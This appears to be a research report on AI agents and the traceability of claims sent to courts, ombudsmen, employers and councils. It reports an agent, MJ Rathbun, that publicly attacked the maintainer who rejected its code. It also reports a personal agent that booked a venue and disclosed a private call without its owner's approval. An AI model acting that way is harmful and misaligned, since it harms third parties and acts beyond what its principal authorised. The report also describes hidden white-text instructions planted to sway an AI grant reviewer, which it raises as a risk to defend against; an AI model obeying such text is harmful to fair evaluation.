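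Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points between the start and end of the agent process, so an agent that had accurately learned a person's views at the start might have been defending a budget the person no longer wanted. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview".

### How instructions change an agent's influence

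The study measured satisfaction and fairness more thoroughly than trust, but 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system. Anthis and colleagues' experiments with simulated people give some support to this worry. In 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence over the final budget if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later. Influence varied by model too, and was highest for agents using Claude Opus 5 and lowest for those using Mistral Large.

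A second set of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, shows how large these effects were. On average, a group's budget was 6.2 percentage points closer to a person's preferences when that person had an agent in the group. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of five brought the budget about 3.4 points closer, and choosing the lowest cooperation setting instead of the highest brought it about 3 points closer. Each of these effects was about half as large as that of having an agent in the group.

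A council that received the final budget therefore couldn't tell whether residents cared strongly about a priority or had merely told their agents to talk more. Publishing the instructions would help, and so would giving every agent the same number of words.

Simulated discussions may also exaggerate agreement. When the researchers let agents draft policies in ordinary language, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 discussions. Real residents might have disagreed over the wording, so quick agreement between their agents would be poor evidence of consensus. The researchers switched to budgets because money for one priority had to come from another.

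### Whose decision a message reports

Participants in the budget study knew that an agent was speaking for them in a discussion they had joined. In ordinary conversation, people may know whose agent they are talking to without knowing whether that person decided anything.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, a personal agent that Borges built on Anthropic's Claude. Liv had an avatar, a phone number, and access to Borges's calendar, email and credit card. Over two months it took part in nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with about 15 to 20 people. Twelve of them later answered written questions.

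When Liv suggested a restaurant, Borges might have just asked for it, might have left a standing instruction weeks earlier, or might have given no instruction at all. The message looked the same in each case. Borges once told Liv to sort out a venue with the group and report back, and Liv completed the booking without Borges reviewing it. Friends couldn't tell whether the choice reflected Borges's taste.

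Every message from Liv could be traced to Borges, but Borges might not have been able to confirm authorising its contents. Naming the person behind a message therefore doesn't make its claims traceable. This uncertainty also gives the principal an excuse, since Borges could disown an awkward message by blaming Liv. When the researchers asked one friend whether Borges or Liv deserved credit for a good analysis, the friend answered "Liv".

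Liv could also be uncertain about who was writing to it. One group member pretended to be Borges and tried to give Liv orders, and Liv noticed that the message's metadata didn't match. Liv could make true statements that Borges hadn't approved, too. When a friend proposed lunch, it answered that the day looked free apart from a family call at 11pm.

These observations come from Borges's own friends, and Borges alone coded the messages and answers. Nobody tested whether members could guess which messages Borges had asked for. Members could also have asked Borges directly, which is much harder for a tenant who receives a message from a landlord's agent than it is among friends. Borges and Gill recommend keeping a record, visible to the people affected, of whether each action came from a request, a standing instruction or the agent's own initiative. A landlord could do this by marking each reply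 "approved by a member of staff" or "sent automatically".

### Claims that pass from one model to another

The calculation that six relays deliver only 83% of claims intact assumes that no relay ever corrects a mistake. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) tested a single step of such a chain. One leading model answered 53 questions over 1,908 trials. In some trials, it received a wrong answer that supposedly came from another system.

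The model adopted the wrong answer 4.2% of the time when it had tools to check the claim and 54.2% when it didn't. Without tools, the rate was 31.6% if the model had to commit to its own answer before seeing the wrong one.

Models can therefore stop some errors as well as pass them on, but how well they stop them depends heavily on access to evidence. An ombudsman's system might make fewer mistakes if it examined the photograph and repair log before it read the landlord's explanation. There may be nothing to check the March date against, so the tenant's case is more like the trials without tools.

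Liu treats all these results as exploratory, because the experiment failed a planned check on how the model used its tools. The prompts also differed in length, which may explain part of the effect of answering first. The experiment tested only a single step, so it can't show how errors build up over a long chain, where one model might repeat a mistake that another had already made more convincing.

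People also lose information when they relay messages. Liu describes two engineers who copy messages between their AI assistants and leave out software versions and settings that the assistants need. Connecting the assistants directly might preserve these details. Liu knows of no peer-reviewed controlled study of how much information human relays lose, so nobody can yet say whether people or AIs distort claims more when relaying them.

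### Shorthand that people find hard to read

People have to understand a relay's messages to correct it. The company Emergence AI built simulated towns where agents live together for long periods. Its *EMERGENCE WORLD* explains that running agents for weeks can reveal social effects and gradual changes in behaviour that a short test would miss.

In the second run, 80 agents spent 16 days in eight towns. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on a report in the *Guardian*, reports that the share of messages human reviewers couldn't follow in the first days reached about 55% for agents using Google's Gemini, 50% for OpenAI's models, over 40% for Claude and 20% for DeepSeek. Messages from agents using Qwen and Mistral remained mostly readable.

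People could have learned much of the shorthand. "Cold read", which agents in one town used 1,472 times, meant verification by someone with no stake in the result. "Name-first" meant putting your own name to a claim and taking responsibility for it. SmarterArticles likens the shorthand to compression rather than a secret code. Professions also develop jargon, and a surveyor's notes may be just as hard for a tenant to read. The percentages therefore don't show how much the reviewers would have understood with a glossary.

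The agents coined many words for checking and responsibility, but their rules encouraged this. The towns' constitution, which Emergence published in *Emergence World* (2026), included an instruction to reward "substantial and verifiable individual contribution". The second run also had a reputation system. Agents negotiating over a repair bill might develop shorthand for quite different things.

When SmarterArticles published its account in September 2026, Emergence had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders couldn't check the percentages or the counts. Other research makes the general finding plausible. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, describes experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 AI agents developed shared conventions by themselves.

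The towns also differ from a dispute between a tenant and a landlord because their agents had their own goals instead of acting for different people. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) points out that many real tasks involve several organisations, and that no single party controls all the agents or is trusted by all of them. It also reports that in the first run, when nothing enforced the towns' rules, all ten Grok agents were gone within four days, while all ten Gemini agents survived. This difference in behaviour gives some support to Chugh and colleagues' suggestion to add institutions to shared norms.

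Shorthand between agents matters most if people rely on logs to settle disputes. A landlord could hand over every message between two agents, and a caseworker might still be unable to follow them. Another AI system could translate, but that would add another intermediary. It would be simpler to require agents to use plain language whenever they exchange claims for different people.

### What an identity, a credential and a log can prove

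Several technical schemes are meant to make agents' messages traceable. Suppose a tenant's AI assistant sends the landlord a letter that says "damp since March", and the landlord wants to know how far to rely on it.

The assistant could first sign the letter with a secret digital key. Anyone could confirm that the key's holder signed these exact words. But Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that a key doesn't identify the person operating the agent or the program the agent is running. Someone else might have taken over the tenant's assistant or changed its code.

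Their system adds checks for both. A biometric test, such as a fingerprint scan, confirms that the owner is operating the agent, and a public record links the agent to that owner. The system also produces a mathematical proof that the agent ran the registered program, without revealing the owner's private data. In the researchers' working prototype, verifying an agent takes milliseconds. The system could show the landlord that the tenant's own, unaltered assistant sent the letter, but that assistant could still have guessed the date from a photo.

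A delegation credential is a signed statement of what an agent may do, such as "may report repairs but may not accept a settlement". Lin and colleagues' system includes such credentials, and Liu proposes limiting an agent's authority according to how much of its principal's records it can read. But a general permission to report repairs doesn't show that the tenant authorised the words "since March". To establish that, the assistant would have to show her the sentence and get her approval before signing it.

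According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not which person or company is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person. Software would apply legal rules when an agent acts, and an agent could lose its authority if its registration was revoked.

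*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which would lead back to the owners. Both schemes are proposals, and the first paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. A register would be most useful when the principal is unknown, for example if an unfamiliar contractor's agent wrote to tell the tenant she owed money for a repair.

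A tamper-evident log can show what the agent did. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) introduces one called PunkGo, built for people who run agents on their own computers. PunkGo computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry. It combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, called the root, remains. The root depends on every entry, so changing any entry changes the root.

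The software proves that an entry belongs to the log by supplying the other fingerprints needed to recalculate the root. For 10,000 entries, the proof needs 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. The landlord could therefore check one entry without reading the tenant's other messages. In Zhang's tests, a typical action took less than 1.3 milliseconds.

The log protects against an agent that tries to alter its own history, but not against someone with full control of the computer, who could replace the entire log. The tenant has that control over her own machine. Zhang suggests adding secure hardware and keeping copies of the root elsewhere. If the ombudsman had received a copy in March, for instance, the tenant couldn't add a March entry in June without the change showing.

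A message can be false even with all these mechanisms in place. The invented cancellation in the scheduling experiment would have passed every one of them, because the liar's own agent sent it with the liar's full authority. But the mechanisms would make the liar easier to trace, which matters for deterrence. In the inspection game, the landlord with 12 checks per 100 claims could deter lying only if it could trace at least about 81% of the liars it caught.

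A log can also support a claim indirectly if it dates from before the dispute. Suppose the ombudsman's copy of the root confirms an entry from 14 March in which the tenant told her assistant that the bedroom wall was wet. She might have been mistaken about the wall, but she can't have backdated the entry in June. A moisture reading from the same day would be stronger evidence, if it came from the right wall.

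## What courts, ombudsmen, employers and agencies have recorded

Institutions that receive claims rarely record whether AI helped write them, so researchers have to estimate this from the text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) does so for documents dated from January 2022 to September 2024.

| Type of text | Documents examined | Estimated share of text written or revised with AI by late 2024 |
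|---|---|---|
| Complaints by US consumers about financial firms | 687,241 | About 18% |
| Corporate press releases | 537,413 | Up to 24% |
| Job postings | 304.3 million | Just under 10% at small firms |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | Nearly 14% |

The researchers compared how often words appeared in human text from before ChatGPT and in AI-generated text. They then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched each period's documents. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 6% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a batch of complaints, about a fifth of the batch probably came from AI. The real calculation combines the evidence from many words.

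This method works for a large batch of complaints but can't identify which ones AI wrote. It also misses AI text that people have edited heavily or that newer models have written in a more human style. The estimates levelled off in 2024, and Liang and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had stopped adopting AI or AI writing had become harder to detect. Nor can the method distinguish a tenant who used AI to correct her spelling from one who sent an AI-written letter without reading it.

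Later research found that the share of web pages containing AI text had not levelled off. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. They sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for errors made by the two AI-text detectors they used. The share was much lower on American government and university sites than on .com sites, so people looking up an official rule are less likely to come across AI text than people reading about a product.

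*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector flagged 9.1% of recent newspaper articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

### Surges in requests to government

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to find out where AI has increased the work of public bodies. The paper defines "agentic flooding" as an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service.

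They searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, housing and courts. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Other model calls collected evidence about each one and reviewed it sceptically, and a human reviewer decided which to include. A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly have made this particular service cheaper to use, for example by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
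- Official statements or another good source showed a matching change in demand. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
- A government source or a reputable third party had publicly attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, passed the screening. Government officials attributed the surge to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Most candidates failed because nobody had publicly attributed a surge to AI. The 84 cases therefore don't show that 4% of government services were affected, because the researchers didn't measure how many services had a surge that nobody explained.

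Schmitz and colleagues say that their data cannot support a causal claim. Laws, prices and the quality of services all affect demand, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. Only 25 cases include figures over time. They argue, however, that anyone who rejects the AI explanation has to explain why many separate bodies in different countries made the same mistake. The argument is reasonable, but the mistakes might not be independent, because officials read the same news about AI and blaming a chatbot is more comfortable than admitting that the service has got worse.

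In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce legally sophisticated text with little effort and handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites alone. This may be partly because agents are harder for officials to notice. A 40-page letter in a chatbot's style stands out, while a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent completed it. But so far, the records contain much more evidence of people using AI drafting tools than of layered representation.

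Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50; both happened in 42. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most people seemed to be acting in good faith, though the dataset also includes mass challenges to American voter registrations and Brazilians who claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. The Brazilian case is the most directly relevant to checking claims, because the benefit depends on a document that used to require a doctor.

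The damage so far has been moderate, and governments have responded in just over half of the cases. In 14 cases they made submitting harder, for instance by blocking some internet addresses from a Japanese consultation. In 21 they introduced AI tools of their own, including one in Brazil to detect fake certificates. These tools mostly handle a single step, but they put AI on both sides of the exchange, in line with the forecast of layered representation.

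### More complaints, with several possible causes

Britain's ombudsmen have reported some of the steepest increases in complaints. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* announced 27,625 complaints about English councils and care services in 2025-26, up 33% in a year, and didn't mention AI. In *What are people complaining about?*, the ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, blamed failing services and a deepening crisis of public confidence. Complaints about benefits and tax rose by 65% and those about housing by 46%. AI might have contributed to all these increases, but everybody can use a chatbot, so chatbots alone don't explain why complaints about some subjects grew so much faster than others.

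Social housing shows why the starting date matters when judging whether AI caused a rise in complaints. Property118's *Housing Ombudsman sets targets to tackle social housing complaints* reports that the Housing Ombudsman's cases rose by more than 500%, to over 13,000, in a five-year period that began before ChatGPT existed. Local Government Lawyer's *Housing Ombudsman demands ‘transformative overhaul’ after 474% surge in repair complaints* links the rise in repair complaints to landlords' poor records and to temporary fixes used in place of proper repairs. The Housing Ombudsman (2025) expects landlords and residents to use AI more in complaints, but that is a forecast.

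Lesley Horton of the Property Ombudsman has given two explanations for rising complaints about letting agents. In Letting Agent Today's *Renters Rights Act triggers huge rise in complaints about letting agents* (2026), she attributed unprecedented demand to a new law that was changing how tenants thought about their rights. PayProp's *Agencies face rising tide of AI-generated complaints* (2026) reports that complaints from tenants then rose by 50% in the first half of 2026, and that Horton said AI was partly responsible. Both explanations can be true, because a tenant may hear about a new right on the news and ask a chatbot how to use it.

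The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54% in 2025, to nearly 3,500, and that the office said chatbots were directing more people to it. The office opened 492 inquiries, up 19%, so the number of inquiries per 100 complaints fell from about 18 to about 14. Chatbots may be sending people to the ombudsman with problems it has no power over, or the office may not have had the staff to investigate more. These explanations have very different implications for checking, but the totals aren't enough to distinguish them.

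Counting complaints also does not show how much work each one takes. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Guardian* report, says that Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025-26, only 5% above the previous peak. In the same article, an association of council lawyers estimated that most complaints are now ten times as long as before. The longest it knew of had about 200 pages. A senior caseworker for an MP estimated that about half of emails involved AI. Both estimates are practitioners' impressions, but the people who have to answer the letters are well placed to notice the change.

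Longer letters can also make it harder to find the claim that needs checking. A tenant whose one useful sentence is "damp since March" may hurt her case by sending it inside three pages of case law. The same article reports that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees information requests, found AI-written requests repetitive and sometimes partly invented, so staff struggled to work out what the person wanted. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, describes staff spending disproportionate time on such complaints at the expense of their main work.

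In the earlier inspection game, lying became worthwhile once claims rose by just over 20% and the number of checks stayed the same. Several of these bodies had a larger rise in a year, but they also closed more cases. The Property Ombudsman resolved 54% more cases in 2025 than in 2024. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales closed 29% more complaints than the year before. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* describes how ombudsmen are sorting cases faster and simplifying the first assessment. Staff may be closing more cases because they have become more efficient or because they look less closely at each one. An ombudsman could find out by having experienced caseworkers re-examine a random sample of closed files from each year.

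### Americans who sue without a lawyer

American federal courts offer better evidence because they record who had a lawyer, what was filed and how each case ended. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers had been involved in roughly 11% of cases for about two decades, but in 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an average of 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022.

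Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs rather than defendants, and it was concentrated in subjects such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the initial work is describing what happened in the required form. Patent and securities cases hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if AI has made complaints easier to write.

Shah and Levy also tested 1,600 complaints with an AI detector. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in cases, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

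Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy still give AI too much credit for the rise in filings. Filings began rising in 2021, household debt was growing, and self-representation had also increased after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2025 the federal government withdrew from consumer and civil rights enforcement, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. The response also questions the AI detector's reliability, because the accuracy study that Shah and Levy cite didn't cover legal text.

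The objection about the detector is only partly convincing. Shah and Levy ran it on 800 complaints from before ChatGPT and it wrongly flagged one, so false alarms on legal text seem rare, though it may still miss AI text that people have reworded. The economic objection is harder to dismiss for 2025. But Georgetown Law puts the peak after the financial crisis at 14%, and *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that the share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. For hardship alone to explain this, it would need to have had a much larger effect than it did after the financial crisis.

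The extra cases make more work for the courts. By the second quarter of 2025, cases involving people without lawyers generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Docket entries include motions, replies and judges' orders. Part of the rise came from the increase in cases, but entries per case also grew from 16.9 to 23.3. The cases took about as long as before.

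Cohen-Sasson comes closest to asking whether AI helps weak claims succeed. The study looked for three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, certain favourite words and a varied vocabulary. It then compared the flagged complaints with others filed after ChatGPT's release, excluding those on standard court forms.

| | Complaints flagged as likely AI-written | Other complaints |
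|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won by the plaintiff, if there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional but did worse. The extra citations don't seem to have fooled judges. The difference in wins could easily be chance, because the flagged group had only 47 clear judgments, and plaintiffs won three of them.

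The higher dismissal rate for flagged complaints may be partly due to the timing of the cases. Cohen-Sasson could include only cases that had ended, and the share of flagged complaints grew from 2023 to 2025. Flagged cases were therefore probably newer on average, and a new case that has already ended was likely dismissed early. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by comparing only cases that have had the same time to finish, and they find little change in how cases without lawyers end. Georgetown Law is more hopeful about their figures, noting that litigants without lawyers now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more. Levy told MLex that these litigants still very rarely win (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

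A dismissal is also weak evidence about whether the plaintiff told the truth. When an American judge decides early whether a complaint can proceed, the judge usually assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit. A well-drafted false complaint can therefore survive this stage. A judge can also dismiss an honest complaint about damp because the tenant filed it in the wrong court.

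German social courts, which handle disputes over welfare benefits, have seen a similar surge. Schmitz and colleagues cite a report by the legal news site LTO that some of these courts attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win. If the new claims succeed about as often as the old ones did, more people are getting money they were owed, and the courts are rejecting more claims.

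### Citations that anyone can look up

The clearest cases of AI inventing evidence that courts have caught involve legal citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline gave a New York court six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

In June 2025, England's High Court dealt together with two matters involving citations of fictitious cases. In the first, a barrister representing a homeless man against Haringey council cited five cases that didn't exist, which the council's lawyers discovered when they tried to look them up. The barrister denied using AI to write the document. In the second, a solicitor relied on legal research the client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 cited cases were fictitious. Lawyers normally check their clients' understanding of the law, but this solicitor passed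 on the client's mistakes under a professional's name.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which held hundreds of entries by the end of 2025. They show that people are submitting fictitious citations and that courts can catch them. All four conditions for checking are present: the filer is known, the law reports are available, judges can impose penalties, and the opposing lawyer has the skill and a strong motive to look.

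But a database of invented citations that were caught can't show how many others went unnoticed. It would grow if lawyers made more mistakes, but also if judges began checking every citation. Invented citations are most likely to go unnoticed when the other side has no lawyer, or when the document goes to an overworked official with no legal database. Schmitz and colleagues recorded that South Korea responded by introducing a service that lets people verify case numbers, so checking a citation takes almost no effort.

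### Public comments from people who didn't send them

Officials who consult the public usually count a comment as the view of the person named on it, which was unsafe even before chatbots. A 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, drew more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A college student submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

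In 2025 Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing limits on gas appliances, sent through CiviClick, a campaigning platform that advertises its use of AI. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that when the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the people named, at least three said they hadn't written to the regulator and knew nothing about the messages. The regulator's board rejected the limits.

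Three denials don't show what share of the 20,000 comments were unauthorised. People may forget that they clicked a campaign's button, and those who reply to an official's email may not be typical of the other commenters. The case does show that staff can test traceability with little effort, by asking people whether they sent the messages that carry their names. It also shows that an agency may decide before anyone has a reliable answer.

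Many of the fake net neutrality comments repeated the same wording, which helped investigators group them. A language model can word each comment differently, which makes fake comments harder to spot.

### Cover letters that stopped helping employers

Researchers have more directly measured a loss of signal value for employers. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short jobs, and used a language model to score how closely each cover letter was tailored to the job.

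Employers were willing to pay considerably more for applicants whose letters were well tailored, but they stopped paying more for tailoring after AI writing tools arrived, as Spence's model would predict.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market to estimate what happens if letters carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The finding that employers stopped valuing tailored letters is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the simulation.

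Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar change in science when they analysed papers from three large online repositories. Complex language, traditionally a sign of good research, was becoming an unreliable one. They also found that AI reduced barriers for researchers who aren't native English speakers. The old signal may therefore have been partly unfair, since fluent English never showed that an experiment was sound. A judge likewise seems to learn little about the strength of a case from the extra citations in Americans' AI-written complaints.

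### An accuser nobody could identify

Most of these records concern people who used AI to write something and then sent it. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun seems to have done much more by itself. It submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and of guarding his territory.

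Readers could check part of this because the proposed code and Shambaugh's reply were public, but they couldn't find out who was behind the accusations. Someone later claimed anonymously to be the agent's operator and denied telling it to attack anyone. Without a name and the complete logs, outsiders couldn't tell whether the agent had acted alone or a person was using it as an excuse. Shambaugh had nobody to complain to or sue, and the operator faced little risk.

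The news site Ars Technica then reported on the dispute using AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never said. Shambaugh pointed this out publicly, and the site retracted the article within days. AI had generated false statements about Shambaugh in both cases, but the second case involved a named publisher with an editor and a reputation to protect.

This incident shows that tracing the person an AI agent acts for is already a practical problem when individuals run their own agents, though one case can't establish how common the problem is.

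### Whether more false claims get through

Rising numbers of complaints are good evidence that institutions are under strain, but also that access has improved, since many people with valid grievances never used to complain. The Housing Ombudsman upheld 71% of the complaints it decided in 2024-25, according to the Chartered Institute of Housing's *Housing Ombudsman publishes 2024–25 Annual Complaints Review* (2025), so most of these residents had good reason to complain. Checking has got worse only if false claims are accepted more often than before.

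The share of complaints that an ombudsman upholds doesn't show how well it checks them, because a careless ombudsman might uphold more. Suppose an ombudsman receives 100 complaints against landlords, of which 20 are unfounded, and catches 18 of those. It upholds the other 82, or 82%. AI then raises the total to 150, of which 30 are unfounded. If the ombudsman still catches 90% of the unfounded complaints, it upholds 123, or 82% again. If it has time to catch only 18, it upholds 132, or 88%. Someone who saw only the rise from 82% to 88% might conclude that landlords had got worse.

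No institution or researcher appears to have published the rate at which false claims were accepted before and after AI writing became common. Cohen-Sasson compared the outcomes of complaints but not whether they were true. Schmitz and colleagues collected reports of strain, and Galdin and Silbert measured how much an employer can learn about ability from a letter. To measure this rate, somebody has to know which claims are false without relying on the institution's verdict, either by reinvestigating a random sample or by planting claims already known to be true or false.

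## Whether human review of machine-mediated public communication works

Institutions make public claims that reach thousands of people who have little reason to check them. AI systems now write news articles and official notices, summarise responses to public consultations, and supply judgements that presenters pass on to their audiences. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person examines the AI output and can change or stop it.

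### What an editor needs to catch an error

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human review by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so by their standard an editor's approval has no value in itself.

Suppose a council asks an AI system to draft a public notice, and the draft says, "The council now repairs 92% of damp homes on time." The housing team's spreadsheet shows that 92% of inspections happened on time, but only 61% of repairs. An editor has until noon to approve the notice. Gaube and colleagues describe five preconditions for effective review, which would apply to her as follows:

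| Precondition | What the editor needs |
|---|---|
| Available information | The spreadsheet as well as the draft |
| Detection | Enough time, and a layout that makes the right figure easy to find |
| Interpretation | The knowledge that an inspection is not a repair |
| Ability to act | The authority and willingness to hold the notice back |
| A feasible intervention | Someone in the housing team who can confirm the figure before noon |

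If an editor sees only the draft, reading it carefully won't help her spot a false sentence that looks just like a true one. Linking each figure to its source would probably help more than reminding her to be thorough.

Nobody can read every comment in a large consultation. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, mentions an American air pollution rule for which officials had to process 700,000 comments. At three minutes each, that is 35,000 hours of reading, or about 20 years of work for one person. An official reviewing an AI summary of that many comments can compare it with only a sample of them. The sample should be random, because checking only the comments that the summary quotes wouldn't reveal what it left out.

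The reviewer and the AI system may also read different text in the same document. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, warns that applicants for public grants could hide instructions to the AI in white text on a white page. A reviewer would see an ordinary application and an unusually favourable AI assessment. Bicakci proposes software that removes hidden text and reports the removal. The software would also produce a signed record of what the AI told the grant panel, but the record couldn't show whether the panel had thought about what it was told.

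Gaube and colleagues want other people to look for problems that an editor would miss. Someone who compared six months of notices with the council's data might find that the system regularly confuses inspections with repairs, and get it fixed. A compliance officer could check that the council follows the rules. But adding reviewers can also cause problems. When the researchers applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread across two official overseers.

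In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books didn't exist. A freelancer had used AI to write the list for a syndication company, which supplied it to the newspaper as part of a ready-made supplement. The freelancer didn't check the titles, which would have taken a few minutes, and the newspaper's editors didn't review the supplement.

The framework is a reasoned proposal from specialists in several fields. They tried it on four kinds of work, including air traffic control and medical diagnosis, to see whether it was usable, but didn't measure whether it reduced errors.

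### Ten years of Go commentary

Sometimes the machine is a better judge than the person who presents its output. In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Programs such as KataGo can now estimate each player's chance of winning at any point in a game. Korean broadcasters show these estimates on screen while professional players explain the game to viewers. The commentators can interpret or question the estimates, but they are weaker players than the AI.

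*When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) studied how commentators talked about AI from 2016 to 2025, using about 1,900 hours of footage from 609 YouTube videos. Software transcribed the speech and searched it for any mention of AI or a program's name, and for talk about win rates, graphs and other figures that come from AI. Only one channel, BadukTV, covered the whole decade.

| Period on BadukTV | AI-related sentences, as a share of all sentences | Share of those that name AI | Sentences naming AI, as a share of all sentences |
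|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to 2017 | 0.38% | 76% | 0.3% |
| 2018 to 2020 | 1.35% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 2.63% | 54% | 1.4% |

Commentators name AI more often than they did just after AlphaGo's victory, according to the last column, which is calculated from the other two. But AI now appears on screen far more than commentators mention it. In 54 broadcasts from the latest period, win-rate graphs were visible an average of 97.99% of the time.

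When commentators do refer to the AI's judgement, they often don't say where it came from. In the early period, one said that "AI clearly has weaknesses". In the latest period, a commentator on the same channel said, "It says to block on this side now", without naming the source. On channels run by individual players, a commentator may point to a move the AI has marked on the board and say, "This side looks good." A viewer can't tell whether this is the commentator's own opinion.

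Kwak argues that naming the AI gives the audience something to question. But in a small sample of live chat, some viewers brought up the AI even when the commentator had given its figures without mentioning it, and one complained that "KataGo's reading really is weak".

A less worrying explanation is that commentators don't need to name the source of a graph that everyone can see, just as football commentators don't keep reading out the score. Kwak replies that commentators still read out the win rates and drop only the label "AI". That doesn't rule out this explanation, since regular viewers already know where win rates come from, and Kwak accepts that speech alone can't settle the question. The share of AI-related sentences that name AI also partly recovered after falling sharply, and the figure for 2016 and 2017 comes from only 72 sentences.

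Kwak considers the habit fairly safe in Go. Both players' positions are fully visible, the AI's evaluations are close to perfect, and little is at stake for the audience, who already assume that a machine is involved. Few of these conditions hold for a council that uses software to predict damp. "Our software estimates a 12% risk of damp in these flats" can easily become "these flats have a 12% risk of damp". A tenant who hears the second version has no reason to ask which software produced the figure or whether anyone inspected her building. Kwak expects similar problems in areas such as finance, where an algorithm's estimate can turn into "your risk score", but hasn't tested this outside Go.

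### How reviewers respond to AI advice

Distrusting AI doesn't necessarily protect reviewers from its mistakes. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and a different team asked 265 physicians to interpret chest X-rays with the help of written advice, some of it wrong. The researchers labeled the same advice as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated its quality lower when they thought it came from AI, but wrong advice made physicians less accurate under either label. Telling the council's editor that AI wrote the draft might therefore lower her opinion of it without helping her find the false sentence.

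More reliable AI can make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 CVs with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, followed its recommendations more automatically and assessed the CVs less accurately than those with the weaker AI.

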